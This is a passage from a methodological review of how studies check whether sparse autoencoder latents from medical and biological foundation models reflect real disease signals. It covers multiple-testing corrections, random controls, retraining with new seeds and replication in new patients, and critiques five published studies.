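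None of these interventions changes anything in a patient. Removing a drain latent from an embedding could lower the predicted risk of sepsis, while removing the drain itself could raise the real risk. Treating a sign can also leave its cause in place, as when draining fluid from the abdomen leaves the cirrhosis that produced it. Holland and colleagues make a similar point about predictions from full embeddings, which may identify patients at risk without showing how to reduce that risk. Showing that a sign causes an outcome would require changing the sign in patients, ideally in a randomised trial, or using a study design that can stand in for one. A latent can be useful for screening without representing a cause, as long as it predicts the disease in the patients a hospital sees.

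## Combining the checks, and which ones published studies ran

A candidate concept can pass one check and fail another, so what a study reports also depends on the order of its checks and the rule for combining them. The following example, with hypothetical numbers, shows how.

### An invented example

A research group has one scan from each of 3,000 patients, 600 at each of five hospitals, A to E. It knows which of ten diseases each patient later developed. The group trains five SAEs that differ only in their seeds, using 100,000 unlabelled scans of other people because 3,000 would be too few. The SAE from seed 1 has 1,500 live latents. Before looking at any diagnosis, the group decides to take its candidates from seed 1 and not to use hospital E's data until the last step.

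Testing every latent against every disease takes 15,000 tests on the 2,400 patients at hospitals A to D. If every null hypothesis is true, about 750 p-values will be below 0.05. Suppose instead that 200 latent-disease pairs have a real link and that 160 of them reach p < 0.05. About 740 of the other 14,800 pairs will also reach p < 0.05 by chance, so 82 per cent of the 900 significant results are false positives.

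The group therefore shuffles the diagnoses among patients within each hospital, keeping each patient's ten diagnoses together, and records the highest of the 15,000 scores after each shuffle. The score is the AUROC's distance from 0.5 in standard errors, which makes rare and common latents comparable. Sixty pairs score above the 95th percentile of these highest scores. There is at most a 5 per cent chance that the 60 include a false link, but the correction discards about 100 real ones.

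Next, the group generates 1,000 random dictionaries, each with 1,500 directions that match the latents in how often they are active. A candidate passes if at most four dictionaries contain a direction that does as well for the same disease. Its p-value is then at most 5/1,001, just under the 0.005 threshold set by a Bonferroni correction for ten diseases. Eighteen of the 60 pairs fail. Their links are still real, but random directions detect them about as well, probably because the disease shifts the embedding in many dimensions at once.

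For the remaining 42 pairs, the group looks for each latent in the other four SAEs. It counts a latent as recurring in one of them if its activations correlate at 0.8 or above with those of a latent there. The group records the result but keeps every pair. It then tests all 42 at hospital E, each in the direction found earlier, with a threshold of 0.05, so about two would pass by chance if all were false.

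| Latent recurs in | Replicated at hospital E | Did not replicate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four other runs | 17 | 7 | 24 |
| One to three | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| None | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| All pairs | 25 | 17 | 42 |

The seven stable latents that failed at hospital E may still have real links. Hospital E has a quarter as many patients as the other four hospitals combined, so a link of the same strength is half as many standard errors from zero there. A link at the Bonferroni threshold for 15,000 tests is 4.65 standard errors from zero in the first 2,400 patients but about 2.3 at hospital E, where it would pass about 75 per cent of the time. About six of 24 real links of that strength would therefore fail there.

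Three latents from the seed 1 SAE replicated as predictors of disease in new patients, even though no other run contained them. A hospital could use this SAE as it stands, but the group must keep its weights, because retraining may not produce the same latents again. The group also has little reason to call these latents basic units of what the encoder represents.

Hospital E can serve this purpose only once. If the group dislikes the result, switches to seed 2 and tests there again, hospital E has become part of the search.

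### Why new seeds cannot replace new patients

All five runs, one per seed, use the same patients and diagnoses, so a link that appears in every run does not count as five separate pieces of evidence. If a latent is stable, its activations are nearly the same in each run, and a chance link between those activations and a disease will appear each time.

The size of this effect depends on the correlation between the runs. When the labels are shuffled, the scores of two matched latents have the same correlation as their activations. The table assumes that none of the 15,000 pairs has a real link. It compares independent runs with runs in which every latent has a match in each run and any two matches have a correlation of 0.95.

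| Requirement | Chance links left if runs were independent | Chance links left with a correlation of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| p < 0.05 with seed 1 | 750 | 750 |
| p < 0.05 in at least three of five runs | 17 | about 690 |
| p < 0.05 in all five runs | 0.005 | about 370 |
| p < 0.05 with seed 1 and again in new patients | 38 | 38 |

Requiring a link to appear in at least three of five runs removes less than a tenth of the chance links, and even requiring all five leaves about half. A single test in new patients removes 95 per cent, because their diagnoses are independent of the coincidences in the first group. Also requiring the same direction of effect would halve the remaining 38.

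Retraining on other data is a harder test of a latent than retraining with a new seed. In *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025) trained separate SAEs on 592,317 immune cells from one collection and 329,762 from another, and identified a set of concepts that recurred across the two. A concept that recurs is less likely to be a peculiarity of one collection, but its link to a disease would still need a separate test in new patients.

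### Choosing the best seed adds tests

If the research group tested all five SAEs against the diagnoses and reported the one with the strongest result, it would have run about 75,000 tests while correcting for 15,000. Choosing the best seed is most misleading for unstable latents, because their activations differ more between runs. For a single latent with no real link to a diagnosis, the smallest of five p-values is below 0.05 about 8.5 per cent of the time if the matched activations have a correlation of 0.95, and about 23 per cent of the time if the latents are unrelated.

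The group could still search all five runs if it repeated the search for every shuffle. Stable latents would then raise the threshold only slightly, because their scores are nearly the same in each run.

### Three rules for combining runs

The simplest rule, used in the example, is to fix one SAE before seeing the labels, correct for its tests, and report the stability of each discovery. The other runs don't change the p-values. The rule's weakness is that seed 1's dictionary may lack a real sign by chance.

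A researcher can also use stability to choose which latents to test, since measuring it needs no labels. If 900 of the 1,500 latents recurred often enough, the number of tests would fall to 9,000 and the Bonferroni threshold would rise from 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁶. Filtering by stability after testing is safe if the correction controls the FWER, because removing discoveries can't create a false one, but it can break control of the FDR. If five of 100 discoveries are false and the filter keeps 40, including all five, the false share rises from 5 to 12.5 per cent.

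Another rule requires the link to pass in most runs, for example three of five. This protects against a finding that depends on how one run happened to divide a concept, but the rule's error rate can exceed that of each run. If each of five runs has a 5 per cent chance of containing a false discovery, then on average 0.25 runs contain one. A false discovery shared by three runs requires at least three such runs, so its probability can be as high as 0.25/3, or 8.3 per cent. Testing each run at 3 per cent lowers this limit to 5 per cent. The rule also rejects real links when other runs split the latent, and a link near the threshold may pass or fail because of small differences between runs.

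The remaining option is to group matched latents from all the runs, average their standardised activations for each patient, and test the average once. The researcher has to form the groups without using the labels. Averaging helps if each run measures the same underlying pattern with its own errors. With a correlation of 0.6 between runs, averaging five runs makes the test statistic about 21 per cent larger than it is for a single run. With a correlation of 0.95, the gain is only 2 per cent. But a group may merge latents that respond to different things, which makes its average harder to name, and a rare latent found in only one run has no matches to average with.

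For most studies, fixing one SAE is the best default because the error guarantee is easy to understand. Testing groups is worth the extra work when the latents are moderately stable and the disease is rare enough that power matters.

### The checks in five studies

Published studies vary in which of these checks they ran. Duan and colleagues searched their ECG dictionary, CADENCE, for latents that track 16 heart diagnoses. The best latent for each diagnosis had an average AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.78 for the best raw dimension. *GeoSAE* (Nerrise, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used 16 latents from brain MRI to predict which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease, with an AUROC of 0.746.

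In *Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues (2026) tried to change one clinical property, such as age, in an EEG embedding without disturbing another. Whether this worked depended on the encoder and the layer. Beattie and colleagues recovered known fish body parts and butterfly wing markings as well as everyday objects. Kendiukhov found that 52 per cent of the latents from Geneformer, a single-cell model, matched entries in biological databases, but few reflected which genes a regulator controls.

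In the table, a dash means that the researchers report no such check.

| Study | Label shuffling | Correction for many tests | Random control | New seeds | Outside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | – | – | Noise features, and removal of a random latent | – | ECGs from another country |
| Nerrise and colleagues | – | Benjamini–Hochberg | Randomly chosen latents | – | Second cohort, for annotations only |
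| Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues | 50 random-label runs, for whole concepts | Benjamini–Hochberg | Latents changed in random order | – | – |
| Beattie and colleagues | – | – | – | – | Separate photographs for objects, but not for butterflies |
| Kendiukhov | Only for links between latents | Benjamini–Hochberg | – | –, but retrained on other cells | Second foundation model and cells from other tissues |

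The missing checks are feasible. Holland and colleagues corrected for 604,185 tests and retested their CT associations in three new groups of patients. Benson and colleagues trained a frozen-decoder baseline on satellite embeddings, Sainsbury and colleagues compared three runs on clinical records, and Vilars and colleagues trained five seeds for each pathology encoder.

### Searches that the error estimates leave out

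Duan and colleagues chose the best latent for each diagnosis on about 15,000 test ECGs and reported its score on the same ECGs. Their confidence intervals treat the chosen latent as fixed, so they don't account for the search. The bias is probably small. About 1.3 per cent of the ECGs in their training set showed ST depression, a change that can indicate poor blood supply to the heart. At that rate, if none of the 6,482 live latents were related to ST depression, the best would still reach an AUROC of about 0.58 on the test set by chance. The chosen latent scored 0.82. They also chose the dictionary's width and sparsity partly by counting latents specific to one diagnosis. At the chosen sparsity, however, the count was almost the same for their dictionary of 8,192 latents (459) as for one of 16,384 (458).

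The search in the butterfly study is harder to judge. Beattie and colleagues ranked latents by selectivity, defined as

selectivity = 2 × |AUROC − 0.5|

which is 0 for no separation between two subspecies and 1 for perfect separation. They trained SAEs with three learning rates and four values of K on each of two layers, and took the most selective latents from the SAEs with the best trade-offs between reconstruction and sparsity. They report no p-values. If each subspecies had 50 images, the most selective of 16,384 unrelated latents in a single SAE would already score nearly 0.5.

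An expert co-author then judged the top five latents for each of three pairs of subspecies, and between 60 and 100 per cent matched a known marking. This is encouraging, but the study made no comparison with lower-ranked latents, which might also match known markings. Claye and colleagues used a better design, in which an immunologist rated 20 random latents and 20 raw dimensions from each of two models in a blinded comparison. The immunologist found the latents easier to interpret.

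In the MRI study, layer 9 of 12 predicted Alzheimer's disease best, and Nerrise and colleagues reported their main result, an AUROC of 0.746, for that layer on the same 926 people. That is only slightly better than simpler methods, since sixteen principal components scored 0.734 and an ordinary SAE scored 0.737. With 343 people who developed the disease, the standard error of the main result is about 0.017, so showing that the difference is real would need a direct comparison on the same people. The paper also gives two scores for the full embedding, 0.687 and 0.732, and the gain over the second is much smaller.

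Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues fine-tuned all three encoders to separate normal from abnormal EEGs before freezing them, and later tested abnormality as a concept, so finding it in the embeddings was expected. They also used only 50 random-label runs. If the p-value comes from counting the runs that at least match the real score, it can't be lower than 1/51, or about 0.02. They tested five concepts in 37 layers, and no p-value computed this way could survive a Bonferroni correction for all 185 combinations. They acknowledge that their method verifies concepts chosen in advance and doesn't discover new ones.

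### Age and repeated scans in the MRI study

Nerrise and colleagues took more care than most with a known confounder. Age affects both the brain's appearance and the risk of Alzheimer's disease, so they calculated the correlation between each latent and each clinical variable with age held constant:

r(latent, diagnosis | age) = (r_LD − r_LA × r_DA) / √((1 − r_LA²)(1 − r_DA²))

Here r_LD is the ordinary rank correlation between latent and diagnosis, and r_LA and r_DA are their correlations with age. If these are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the adjusted correlation is 0.13. The adjustment removes the part of the link that rises or falls steadily with age, but a more complicated age effect could remain.

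They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the p-values. Their main collection has 13,218 scans from 1,974 people, about 6.7 per person. They kept one scan per person when predicting Alzheimer's disease, but they don't describe doing so for these correlations. If they treated every scan as an independent observation, many p-values are too small and some of the annotations may be false.

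### Random controls that test something else

None of the five studies compared its latents with a matched random dictionary. Nerrise and colleagues based their main result on the 16 latents that were active most often. As a control, they drew 16 of their 161 live latents at random, and these predicted Alzheimer's disease with an AUROC of only 0.574. This shows that the most frequently active latents predict better than a random selection from the same SAE, but not whether training the dictionary helped.

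Kendiukhov compared the latents with the 50 main directions of variation at each layer and found that 99.8 per cent had a cosine of 0.7 or less with all of them. Kendiukhov interprets this as evidence of massive superposition. However, a random direction in Geneformer's 1,152 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.03 with any given direction, so nearly every latent in a random dictionary would also meet this criterion. The database annotations found for 52.5 per cent of these latents are better evidence of biological content, but that percentage should also be compared with the one for a random dictionary.

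Duan and colleagues included a random control when they removed latents from embeddings. For each target, they found the latent that contributed most to a linear predictor's output and set it to zero in 80 ECGs. The predicted log odds fell by 0.62 for left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction, and by 0.27 for death within a year. Removing a random latent with similar activity had no effect. But they had selected the top latent for its contribution to the same output, so a larger fall was almost guaranteed.

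The EEG control tests the researchers' question more directly. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues replaced the activations of more and more latents with the average for a target group, starting with the latents most closely aligned with the concept. They measured how quickly classifiers lost the ability to detect the target concept and a second, unrelated one, then subtracted the result of changing latents in random order. The method changed age and abnormality selectively in two layers of the encoder SleepFM. In the layers they highlight in the encoder REVE, it changed abnormality no more selectively than changing latents in random order did, even though classifiers could easily detect abnormality there.

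### Retraining and outside data

Kendiukhov's study shows why a small number of successes needs a second run. The data came from cells in which experimenters had reduced the activity of one gene at a time. At least one latent changed for 92 of 100 genes. A more demanding test used 48 transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. Only three passed, meaning that the latents that changed were linked to the genes the factor is known to control.

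Kendiukhov then retrained the SAE on a mixture of the original cells and cells from other tissues. Five factors passed, but none was among the original three. If the two runs had picked three and five factors at random, they would have shared none 71 per cent of the time, so the successes look like chance, although the change of training data could also explain the difference. The 92 per cent figure also needs caution, because the test compared gene positions within cells, and the thousands of positions from 20 cells are not independent.

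Tests on outside data were most convincing for broad patterns. Duan and colleagues applied their frozen SAE to 21,799 ECGs from another country, where the best latents averaged 0.825 across the diagnostic tasks, compared with 0.720 for the best raw dimensions. Because they searched for the best latents again on the new data, this result shows that the dictionary contains useful latents there, but not that the latent chosen for a diagnosis at the first hospital keeps that role.

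Nerrise and colleagues applied individual latents to an Australian cohort. The latents' age-adjusted correlations with diagnosis agreed well between the cohorts (r = 0.89). Only 11 people in the Australian cohort progressed from mild cognitive impairment to Alzheimer's disease, too few to test the prediction the researchers had set out to make.
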